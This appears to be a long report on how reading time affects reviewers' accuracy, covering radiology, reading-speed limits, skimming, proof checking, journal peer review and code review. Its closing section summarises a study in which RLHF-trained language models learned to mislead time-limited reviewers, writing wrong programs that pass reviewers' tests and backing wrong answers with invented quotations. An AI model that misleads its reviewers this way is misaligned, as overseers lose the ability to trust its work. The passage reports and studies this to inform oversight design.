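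### Reading at twice the usual speed

In *The tradeoff dilemma*, Keen (2015) describes a pilot experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues with five experienced radiologists. The researchers graded 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis by difficulty and measured each radiologist's normal reading time, which averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time. Another experienced radiologist checked the reports for mistakes.

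At normal speed, the five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%). At double speed, they made them in 16 of 60 (27%), including five in the simplest group of scans. The researchers took this as a sign that hurrying makes people miss obvious problems as well as subtle ones.

A test on all 120 readings gives p = 0.032, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that range treats the readings as independent, although they came from only five radiologists. Four of the five made more major misses when they hurried. If speed made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, four or more would do worse about 19% of the time. Determining whether the radiologists became worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones, or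 just more willing to call a scan normal, would also require a false-alarm rate.

Even so, the result helps in judging whether to hurry. Reading at double speed saved about five minutes per scan and added one major miss for every six scans, so radiologists saved about half an hour for each extra miss. If the true increase in the rate of major misses was only 3 percentage points, they saved nearly three hours for each one. Hurrying would then make sense only if a major miss did less harm than losing three hours of work, which is hard to believe when the miss is a cancer or an abscess.

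Other experiments are less clear. Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, describe a study by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists each read 90 images in three batches at different speeds. False alarms fell under time pressure. Nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

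Whitaker and Cox tested 21 final-year student radiographers, who judged 30 X-rays of limbs and pelvises, half of them abnormal. Seven students had 15 seconds per image, seven had 30 seconds and seven had no limit.

| Time per image | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 80% | 14% | 83% |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 26% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 76% | 27% | 75% |

The students with the least time did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One very slow and inaccurate student lowered the results of the group with unlimited time, and students who finished early may have disturbed the rest as they left. At most, the test suggests that 15 seconds is enough for students to find many fractures and dislocations, and that they may convince themselves of injuries that aren't there if they keep looking.

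Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises a review of this research by Muroff and Berlin, who object that many of the studies used few radiologists and few images. They accept such designs for pilot studies but not as a basis for claims about radiology in general.

### Reading times from everyday work

Hospitals log when a radiologist opens an image and when they sign the report, so researchers can also look for a connection between time and error without asking anyone to hurry. At a London teaching hospital, Stefan Lazic compared 57 scans and X-rays on which the reader had missed a finding with error-free ones that the same reader had reported. He also matched them by type of scan, part of the body, reason for the examination and time of day.

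According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), CT scans with a missed finding took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without one. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes, respectively. Neither difference was significant. But with only 27 CT scans in each group and widely varying times, Lazic could not have ruled out a true difference of eight minutes in either direction.

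Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues compared brain and spine scans that were read with and without errors, matched by radiologist and type of scan. Yee reports in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* that longer interpretation times were associated with 18% higher odds of an error, and busier shifts with 27% higher odds. A difficult scan could cause both the error and the longer time, though Yee describes the errors as leading to the longer times. The measure of time was also rough. It was the number of minutes since the radiologist completed the previous report, so a phone call between two scans counted as interpretation (Medical Xpress, 2023).

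Breast screening gives clearer evidence because two readers often judge the same images independently. In the Oslo Tomosynthesis Screening Trial, researchers recorded how long readers took to interpret ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports the median times.

| Reader's verdict | Ordinary mammograms | With tomosynthesis |
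|---|---|---|
| Correctly approved a normal case | 32 s | 76 s |
| Missed a cancer | 48 s | 78 s |
| Found a cancer | 88–106 s | 146–151 s |

Readers spent at least as long on most of the cancers they missed as they typically did on normal cases. They were faster on only 21 of the 91 misses (23%). Reading faster than usual can therefore explain only a minority of the misses, although the usual pace may itself have been too quick for some cancers.

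In the trial, signs of haste were more common for spiculated (star-shaped) cancers that only tomosynthesis had revealed. Readers who found these cancers took a median of more than 200 seconds, while those who missed them took about a minute. Part of this gap arises because readers who find a tumour keep the case open to examine and record it. But in 13 of 28 cases where the tumour was clear enough to act on, the reader who missed it had spent less time than the median for a normal case, so a longer look might have caught it.

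Longer viewing is also associated with more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study of mammograms in which each additional minute of viewing was associated with 1.12 times the probability of correctly detecting a cancer and, among radiologists who were very confident in their assessment, 1.42 times the risk of a false alarm. When those confident radiologists flagged a mammogram after a long look, it was weaker evidence of cancer than when they did so after a short look. But the extra minutes may not have caused the false alarms, because radiologists spent longer on images with something notable in them.

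In another study, neuroradiologists were reading 6.0 cases an hour (about 10 minutes per case) when they failed to notice a finding, and 5.0 an hour (12 minutes per case) when they misinterpreted one. This fits the idea that more time helps people notice things more than it helps them interpret what they have noticed.

### Busy shifts and long shifts

Studies of workload cover far more scans but measure time less directly. Hanna and colleagues' *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. The company's quality checks found 4,294 major errors, or 0.15% of examinations. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts in which they made a major error, compared with 68 across all shifts.

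Most or all of that difference could be an artefact rather than evidence against heavy workloads, because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make an error. The number of scans per shift varied widely at this company, with a standard deviation of 60. If every scan had the same 0.15% chance of an error, however busy the shift, the shifts with errors would still average about 120 scans.

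The researchers also found that errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift, which suggests fatigue. Giving a tired radiologist more minutes per scan might not help if it makes the shift longer. Health Imaging also reports that the company's radiologists probably read more urgent and overnight scans than most radiologists do, and in quieter surroundings.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the artefact by dividing the errors by the number of scans. They found 643 errors at one American academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. The error rate per 1,000 scans was 1.34 on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The paper describes the last rate as 226% higher than the lowest, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. On shifts of 91 or more scans the rate fell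 to 2.07, which the researchers attribute to the small number of such shifts.

A radiologist who spends an entire nine-hour shift reading has 28 minutes per scan if there are 19 scans and six minutes if there are 90. The study can't isolate the effect of time per scan. Busy shifts may also involve more interruptions and more tired radiologists, and the analysis did not adjust for shift length or other differences between shifts. The mix of scans may also differ. Ivanovic and colleagues suspect that busy shifts contain more simple cases, which would hide some of the harm. Trainees had drafted about 40% of the reports, so the senior radiologist was often checking a draft.

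Most errors also went unrecorded. The paper cites rates of 2–6% for major errors in radiology, but the hospital's database contained errors for only 0.24% of scans. If the hospital's true rate was 2–6%, the database captured 4–12% of the errors, and the pattern across shifts could depend on which errors were recorded.

Radiology Business reports a study of radiology residents that comes closer to measuring time pressure. The residents made more errors on busy shifts, when their odds of a miss were nearly three times as high, and also during busy moments within a shift. Fatigue stays about the same from one hour to the next, so time pressure is a more likely cause of the errors in those busy moments. But the most urgent patients may also arrive during busy hours.

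### Software that marks or sorts the images

A hospital can use software to direct how radiologists spend their reading time instead of giving them more of it. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older generation of this software, marks places on a mammogram that may show cancer. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* tested how CAD affected the accuracy and reading time of seven breast radiologists and 13 residents. The breast radiologists read faster with CAD, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Their average time for a set of images fell 18%, from 127 to 104 minutes, while their hit rate on masses stayed at about 74% and their false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 21% to 19%.

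With the marks, the residents' hit rate rose from 63% to 68%, and their false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 20%. Their d′ was about 1.3 with or without the marks, so they apparently became more willing to report cancer rather than better at telling it from normal tissue.

Results from ordinary practice were mixed. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* describes a 2011 study of a large group of women in which CAD increased false alarms without significantly improving detection. A later study of another large group found that CAD helped detect some early cancers. The software is known for marking normal tissue, and a radiologist who checks each mark has less time for the rest of the image.

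Newer systems also determine how many people read each image. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

According to the trial's first results, published in 2023, the AI-supported group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists detected 244 cancers in that group compared with 203 in the standard group. The trial measured workload by the number of readings, not by the time each one took, so radiologists may have read the low-risk images faster and the high-risk ones more slowly, or kept to their usual pace. The result is good evidence that a screening programme can drop many second readings without detecting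 fewer cancers, but it doesn't show that radiologists can safely spend less time on an image.

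## Measurements of reading speed and the time a file needs

Radiologists can take in much of a chest X-ray within seconds, but people read text only a few words at a time. The average adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, so a 3,000-word file takes more than 12 minutes to read in full. A reviewer who needs only one figure from the file can finish much sooner, but is unlikely to notice errors elsewhere in it.

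### How fast people read

The average reading speed comes from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which combined 190 studies of 18,573 adults reading ordinary text silently in their own language, for comprehension or pleasure. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 230 to 246 wpm, but individual speeds vary much more, with most adults reading non-fiction at between 175 and 300 wpm. Psychologists had often given 300 wpm as the normal rate, and Brysbaert traces one influential version of that figure to ten undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

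Harder texts take longer. In one experiment, people read easy passages at 262 wpm and difficult ones at 182. Brysbaert suggests adjusting the average for the length of the words:

expected rate = 238 × 4.6 / average letters per word

Words in English non-fiction average 4.6 letters. If the words in a decision notice average 5.1 letters, the expected reading rate is 215 wpm. The formula accounts for only part of the difficulty, since it predicts 203 wpm for the difficult passages in that experiment.

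People also read more slowly in a second language. Reasonably proficient Dutch-English bilinguals read a novel 17% more slowly in their second language. Among Japanese students reading easy English passages, those who understood most of the text read at 139 wpm, and the rest read at 61 wpm. People read aloud at an average of 183 wpm, so a panel needs more than 16 minutes to hear a 3,000-word file.

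These rates are probably too high for a reviewer, who has to look for mistakes as well as follow the text. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading, but he describes an old speed test that resembles it. Students read paragraphs of about 52 words and marked a word near the end of each that spoiled its meaning. They averaged 154 wpm in 1928 and 130 wpm in 1978, including the time they took to mark the words. In a similar test with much easier paragraphs, students managed about 309 wpm.

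Careful study is slower still. In a 1931 experiment, students who read psychology texts as fast as possible reached 212 wpm, while those who read as carefully as possible reached 122 wpm and remembered more. However, Brysbaert found little evidence that people who naturally read faster understand less.

People may also spend part of the time on something else. In one study, students observed in a laboratory took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter, while others reported taking 69 minutes at home. The two groups did equally well on a quiz, although the home readers took it later. If a log shows that a file was open for 13 minutes, the reviewer had time to read it but may not have done so.

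### Why reading speed has a ceiling

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps and take in text during the pauses between them, called fixations. In a rough calculation by Seidenberg, which Brysbaert cites, a reader makes about four fixations per second, or 240 per minute, and sees about seven letters clearly in each. That comes to 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words if each word takes up five letters and a space.

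To read every word at 1,000 wpm, a reader would have to take in 25 letters per fixation instead of seven, or make 14 fixations per second instead of four. Rayner and colleagues conclude that people cannot read faster than 1,000 wpm without a severe loss of understanding.

Software can remove the need for eye movements by flashing words one at a time in the same place. In an experiment with passages of about 100 words, six of nine people could follow text this way at 1,652 wpm, the fastest rate the equipment allowed. They only had to answer three of four questions correctly, and nobody could keep up such a rate for long. Other participants read a chapter of a novel this way for more than 20 minutes and could pause whenever they needed to. They averaged only about 200 wpm and understood less than people who read the chapter in a book.

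The ceiling therefore seems to depend on both people's eyes and how fast they can process language. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's silent reading rate is very close to the rate at which they take in speech most efficiently. Earlier studies had found that people still understand speech well at up to about 275 wpm, much faster than people normally talk.

Champion speed readers claim much higher rates. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) describes how Anne Jones went through a new Harry Potter novel in about 47 minutes in 2007, at over 4,200 wpm, and then summarised it for the press. At the average rate for fiction, 260 wpm, the novel would take more than 12 hours. Howard Berg claims to reach 30,000 wpm. A good summary shows that someone has grasped the plot, which they can do by skimming, but not that they would have noticed a wrong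 date on a particular page. Elizabeth Schotter, who co-wrote the paper, told the Association for Psychological Science that "there's no quick fix", and urged people to ask for evidence when a method promises to double or triple their speed with no loss of understanding.

### The shortest time for reading a file in full

Reported quick approvals include reviews of about 1.2 and 20 seconds. The next table shows how many words a person can read in those times and in two minutes. The last column uses 500 wpm, which the reading researcher Tinker considered very fast even for easy material.

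| | 175 wpm | 238 wpm | 500 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words read in 1.2 seconds | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Words read in 20 seconds | 58 | 79 | 167 |
| Words read in 2 minutes | 350 | 476 | 1,000 |
| Time to read 3,000 words | 17.1 min | 12.6 min | 6.0 min |

Someone who reads at 300 words per minute (wpm) can finish a 3,000-word file in ten minutes, so an auditor should not assume that a reviewer who closed it after ten minutes skipped part of it. Finishing the file in two minutes would require reading at 1,500 wpm, so a reviewer who closed it that quickly almost certainly did not read it all.

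The review may still have been useful. A reviewer who only has to confirm that a form is signed can ignore nearly all the text. Someone who knows a standard letter well can skip its fixed wording. If 900 of the 1,100 words in a notice come from a template, reading the other 200 takes about 50 seconds. But a reviewer who skips the template wording won't notice if the clerk has used an outdated version or deleted a "not" from one of its sentences.

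A reviewer may also read a summary. Brysbaert jokes that anyone who reads the 196-word abstract of his 35,000-word article in 50 seconds has read the article at 42,000 wpm. The abstract may contain everything most people want from the article, but they can't check the calculations from it. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a decision from a summary relies on whoever wrote it to have noticed and included anything that counts against the decision.

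### What skimmers read and remember

Reviewers who are short of time can also skim, reading some parts and skipping others. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) tested how well this works with two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words each, on hypnosis and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The 32 students had a little over five minutes per article, so they would have had to read at 600 wpm to finish it. They skimmed one article. For the other, they could see only the first or second half, which they read at their normal speed.

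The students then judged whether statements were true or false according to the article. Some statements were about important points or minor details, and others were inferences from the text. In the table, rejecting a false statement corresponds to a justified objection, and rejecting a true statement corresponds to a false alarm.

| Statements | How students read | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ |
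|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important points | Skimmed it all | 72% | 17% | 1.67 |
| Important points | Read half | 71% | 33% | 1.13 |
| Minor details | Skimmed it all | 60% | 30% | 0.92 |
| Minor details | Read half | 68% | 39% | 0.86 |
| Inferences | Skimmed it all | 69% | 23% | 1.38 |
| Inferences | Read half | 73% | 32% | 1.21 |

Skimming improved sensitivity to the important points, but the differences for details and inferences were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more true statements, and skimmers were hardly any better at rejecting false ones. After skimming, the students were also more inclined to call any statement true. This shift appeared in two of the paper's four experiments, so it may depend on the layout of the text. A reviewer with the same shift would approve more errors.

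In another experiment, Duggan and Payne tracked students' eyes as they skimmed. The students spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph, on paragraphs near the top of a page, and on earlier pages. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers start a paragraph and move on once it stops giving them enough new information. An error in the last line of a paragraph near the end of a file is therefore the least likely to get any attention.

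In this experiment, the comparison group could see either the first or the second half of every paragraph, and skimming gave no significant advantage over either. The benefit in the first experiment may have come from sampling the whole article rather than any skill at finding the important parts. Earlier research also gave little sign of such a skill. In 1982, Masson found that faster reading reduced d′ about equally for important and unimportant statements, although his texts were only 400 to 1,000 words long. But when Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements for *Skim reading by satisficing*, they found that readers did focus on the most important information, and that this improved their test results.

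How well skimming works also depends on how easily people can move around a text. When students had to return to a menu page to get from one topic to another, their d′ for important points was 1.19 after skimming, no better than after reading half the article. With direct links between topics, it was 1.44 after skimming and 1.05 after reading half. A reviewer who has to open each document in a file from a separate menu may also lose the benefit of skimming.

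Time pressure also affects which documents people choose. *Adaptive browsing* (Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, 2012) found some support for the idea that learners with less time spend a larger share of it on the easier texts in a set. That makes sense for someone learning about a topic, but a hurried reviewer who did the same would neglect a difficult medical report in favour of a simple covering letter.

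### Finding an answer in 45 seconds

Reviewers often have a specific question, which should make skimming easier. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests language models with multiple-choice questions about long articles. People also answered the questions with and without a time limit, so the work is a useful experiment on human readers too. The articles were stories and magazine pieces of about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and the readers were online workers who had passed a comprehension test.

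In the timed condition, people first read the question and its four possible answers with no time limit. They then had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords. After the article disappeared, they had 5 seconds to answer. At the average reading speed, a person can read about 160 words in 40 seconds.

Readers with a time limit got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Readers without a limit took roughly 50 to 60 minutes to read the article carefully and answer 20 questions about it, and they got 91.2% right. In the standard model for a choice between four answers, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.8 and 2.5. The researchers settled the correct answers partly by majority vote among the untimed readers, which may have raised that group's score a little. But in a separate check, the majority answer of three new readers was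 right 93.5% of the time.

The experiment probably exaggerates how badly people do in 45 seconds, because question writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right. When the researchers added questions that were easy to look up, such as who spoke a quoted line, timed readers got 83.8% right. The timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, perhaps because they learned better ways to search.

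However, the timed readers may have answered some questions correctly without using the article. One language model got 43.3% of the questions right when given only the questions and answer choices. Pang and colleagues do not report how people would have done without the article, so it is unknown how much the 40 seconds of reading helped. A reviewer can likewise reach a correct verdict because a decision looks plausible, without learning anything from the file.

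### Two ways to check a benefits file

Suppose a benefits file contains a 1,200-word application form, a 400-word letter from the applicant's employer, a 300-word letter from the landlord and an 1,100-word decision notice. At 238 wpm, the form takes about 5 minutes to read, the two letters together take about 3 minutes and the notice takes about 4.6 minutes, for a total of 12.6 minutes.

Another reviewer only checks that the income in the notice matches the employer's letter. Reading the two relevant sentences, about 40 words in total, takes 10 seconds. If opening the documents and finding the sentences takes another 20 seconds, the check takes 30 seconds.

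| Error | Could the income check catch it? | Could a full reading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The notice gives an income of 5,400 and the employer's letter gives 4,500 | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer compares the figures |
| The notice grants help with rent until June, but the landlord's letter shows that the tenancy ended in March | No | Yes, if the reviewer connects the dates |
| The notice grants the claim but gives reasons for refusing it | No | Yes |
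| The clerk used the right figures but added them up wrongly | No | Only if the reviewer redoes the sum |
| The applicant did not mention a second job | No | No, unless another document reveals it |

The full reading still doesn't include time to redo the sum or judge whether the reasons justify the decision.

In a queue of 1,000 such files, 50 decisions might be wrong: 15 because of a miscopied income, 20 because of other errors that a full reading would expose, and 15 because of errors that neither check can catch. If reviewers notice every error their check can expose, the income check finds 15 errors in 8.3 hours, and a full reading finds 35 in 210 hours.

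Catching each of the 20 extra errors therefore takes about 10 hours of reading. With the earlier example's figures, catching an error saves 590 minutes, or 9.8 hours, so reading the rest of every file isn't quite worthwhile. For someone who reads at 300 wpm, catching each extra error takes 7.9 hours, and a full reading is worthwhile. If the log records both checks as "reviewed", nobody can tell from it whether 35 or 15 wrong decisions are still in the queue.

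## Experiments on checking arguments, proofs and code

To check an argument, a reviewer has to read every step and test it against the steps before it. One bad step can invalidate the conclusion, even if the rest are correct. In a benefits decision, for example, a clerk might get the income, rent and dates right, then apply the rule for couples to a single person. Experiments with proofs, manuscripts and computer programs show that such checking takes minutes or hours, and that people miss many errors even then.

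### A 20-step argument with one flaw

Suppose one step in a 20-step argument is wrong, and a reviewer judges each step correctly 95% of the time. The reviewer has a 95% chance of catching the flaw. But the reviewer also has a 5% chance of objecting to each of the 19 sound steps, so the chance of at least one false objection is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. If all 20 steps are sound, that chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

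A reviewer who rejects every argument that draws an objection rejects 98% of arguments with one flaw and 64% of sound ones. This gives a d′ of 1.7 for whole arguments, compared with 3.3 for single steps. If 50 of 1,000 arguments were flawed, this reviewer would reject 49 of the flawed ones and about 609 of the sound ones.

The reviewer could demand more evidence before objecting. To reject only 10% of sound arguments, the reviewer would have to object mistakenly to no more than one sound step in 190. With the same sensitivity, the chance of catching the flaw would fall from 95% to 77%. It is better to judge a second time only the steps the reviewer objected to.

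| What the reviewer checks | Steps judged in a sound argument | Chance of catching a single flaw | Chance of a false objection to a sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, chosen at random | 5 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 steps, chosen at random | 10 | 48% | 40% |
| All 20 steps | 20 | 95% | 64% |
| All 20, then again any that drew an objection | 21 on average | 90% | 5% |

The second look adds only about 5% to the work, because the reviewer raises an average of one mistaken objection per sound argument. The second look helps this much only if the reviewer's second judgment is independent of the first.

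The model also treats each step as a separate task, but a step can depend on any of the earlier ones. Twenty steps form 19 pairs of neighbours but 190 pairs in total, and 40 steps form 780. A reviewer who compares each step only with the one before it will miss a contradiction between step 3 and step 17. Reading time grows in proportion to an argument's length, but the time needed to look for contradictions can grow much faster.

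### How mathematicians and students read proofs

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 12 mathematicians with 18 first-year students at the same British university. Each person read six short arguments on a screen and decided whether each was a valid proof, while a camera tracked their eyes. They could take as long as they liked.

The two groups took similar amounts of time. The researchers' figures imply about 13 minutes of looking for the mathematicians and 11 for the students, or roughly two minutes per argument. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not.

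One of the three arguments had nine lines, only one of which was false. The false line was the claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55% of the students did. Nobody had hurried the students, so a two-minute minimum review time would have changed little.

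The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, and the students 53 times. Most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines. In a post for Oxford University Press (2016), one of the researchers contrasts this with ordinary reading, which is fairly linear. In the nine-line argument, both groups looked back more where a line needed an unstated reason to follow from the one before, and the increase was larger for the mathematicians. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with the mathematicians' 45%, so they had less time for the words that connect the formulae.

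The recordings don't support mathematicians' common claim that they skim a proof before checking the details. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the students two-thirds of the way through. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* also found no evidence of skimming when experts read research papers. A deadline halfway through the usual time would therefore tend to leave the last line of a proof unread, whereas someone skimming a text at least samples all of it.

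People may read back and forth because of the material rather than because they are looking for errors. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people to read proofs either to check them or to understand them, and found negligible differences in their eye movements. A reader can hardly understand a proof without asking why each line follows, but can understand a letter or a report quite well without testing its claims.

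### Where the time goes

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight mathematicians think aloud as they judged arguments about whole numbers. The first four arguments were short and supposedly came from students. The mathematicians took between 5 and 20 minutes to judge all four, and six finished in under 10. Weber then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments of the kind that might appear in a journal. Five of the eight had time for only two.

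The mathematicians divided their time very unevenly. Across all the arguments, they came to 225 claims whose truth they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and were undecided about 6. They accepted the other 77 only after working out a reason, and 71 of those were in the harder arguments. In the evidence accumulation model, a reviewer who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough divides time similarly.

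The mathematicians rarely worked out a full proof for the 77 doubtful claims. They constructed a short proof for 15, reasoned informally about 33 and tried examples for 19. One mathematician accepted that every whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of two after trying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. In two cases, a single example was enough. These shortcuts save time, but they depend on knowing which examples are likely to expose a false claim.

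The mathematicians found some flaws in much less time than a full check would take. Seven of the eight began by looking at an argument's assumptions and the type of proof. One student assumed the conclusion in the second line of an argument, and one mathematician rejected the argument as soon as he read that assumption, so the minimum informative time for that flaw is a few seconds.

The mathematicians' expectations also affected how carefully they checked. Six of the eight said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they were more inclined to think a doubtful claim wrong if a student had written it. One explained that if he gave students the benefit of the doubt he gave colleagues, "I would never get done grading". Another said he would probably just believe a published proof in a field he didn't know. He starts so close to approval that he needs almost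 no evidence to approve the proof, like a reviewer checking drafts from a machine they trust.

### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected a short argument that earlier researchers had presented as a genuine proof. Seven of the eight mathematicians Weber studied accepted the same argument, and the eighth objected to its awkward opening. Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split evenly on another argument. Some of those who rejected it thought it left too many assumptions for the reader to fill in, and one was unsure how it defined its basic terms.

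Such a split arose over one of Weber's student arguments, which inferred that 3 divides n from the fact that 3 divides n × n, without citing the standard theorem that justifies this step. Five mathematicians rejected the argument, two accepted it and one declined to decide, because the verdict depended on which theorems the students were allowed to use. The same five-line argument could therefore be acceptable in a journal but inadequate in an exam.

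A larger survey suggests that experts agree much more about ordinary cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed about three, which were two textbook proofs and an argument that relied only on examples. But 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted one consisting of a picture.

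If two competent people disagree about whether a gap is an error, another ten minutes may not resolve the disagreement. An organisation that wants to test its reviewers needs to plant errors that experts agree on, such as the false claim about remainders, and to tell reviewers how much of an argument can go unstated.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with known errors. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. William Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious drug trial report containing ten major errors. About 200 reviewers found roughly a third of the errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed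 to support the conclusions.

In the second test, all the reviewers received the same bad paper, and their verdicts still indicated how closely they had checked it. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. An acceptance therefore often meant that the reviewer had missed errors.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors, and trained some of them after the first paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a small effect.

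| Test | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 (major) | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 (major) | 2.6 | 29% |

None of these reviewers had to decide in seconds, so a short deadline cannot explain the misses. But the tests may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the other seven. The tests also give no false-alarm rate, so they can't separate the ability to detect errors from readiness to criticise.

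A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still have good reason to reject it, so review is much better at stopping papers with many errors than at finding the one flaw in a good paper. If a paper has nine errors and a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of finding each, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the paper has only one error, the reviewer's chance of finding it is 29%. With three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 64%.

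### How fast people can inspect code

In a program, as in a long argument, each line depends on earlier ones and one mistake can spoil the result. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from programmers on a training course who reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers adjusted for the programmers' ability. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

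At that rate of 200 lines per hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line, so a 20-second review covers about one line and a 1,000-line program takes five hours. The figure is only a rough guide to reviewing someone else's code, because people reviewing their own code already know what each line is for but may also overlook the same mistake twice. The reported share of defects found is probably too high, because it leaves out defects that were never discovered.

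### Authors who learn what reviewers check

The table for the 20-step argument assumes that the flaw is equally likely to be in any step, so a reviewer who checks five steps has a 24% chance of catching it. If the author knows which five steps the reviewer usually checks, the flaw can survive in one of the other 15, and the chance falls towards zero. This can happen without the author intending it, if drafts that pass the usual checks are rewarded and the author produces more like them.

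Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, Llama-2-7B for questions about long texts and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems. They trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for getting models to produce answers that people approve of. People judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced them.

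The text questions came from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. For each question, reviewers saw a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The 35 reviewers had three minutes per answer, enough to read roughly a fifth of a passage, since reading one in full takes about 16 minutes. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own test cases.

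| Task and what the training rewarded | Time limit | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text question, predicted approval of this kind of answer | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text question, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program, passing the two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

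The models hardly became more accurate. Reviewers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points overall, but by 18 to 24 points for wrong answers. That pattern would be unlikely if reviewers had only become more willing to approve answers in general, so they had probably become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After the first kind of training, they gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

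Reviewers worked at least as hard after the model was trained. Those who checked text answers used the full three minutes both before and after training. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Review times alone would not have revealed a problem.

The programming task shows how this happened. In a pilot, reviewers relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed every test its reviewers thought of. In one case, its program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so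 reviewers relied more on the tests that misled them.

In the text answers, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong choices and backed them with selected or invented quotations. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. Catching a genuine quotation used out of context takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the surrounding text.

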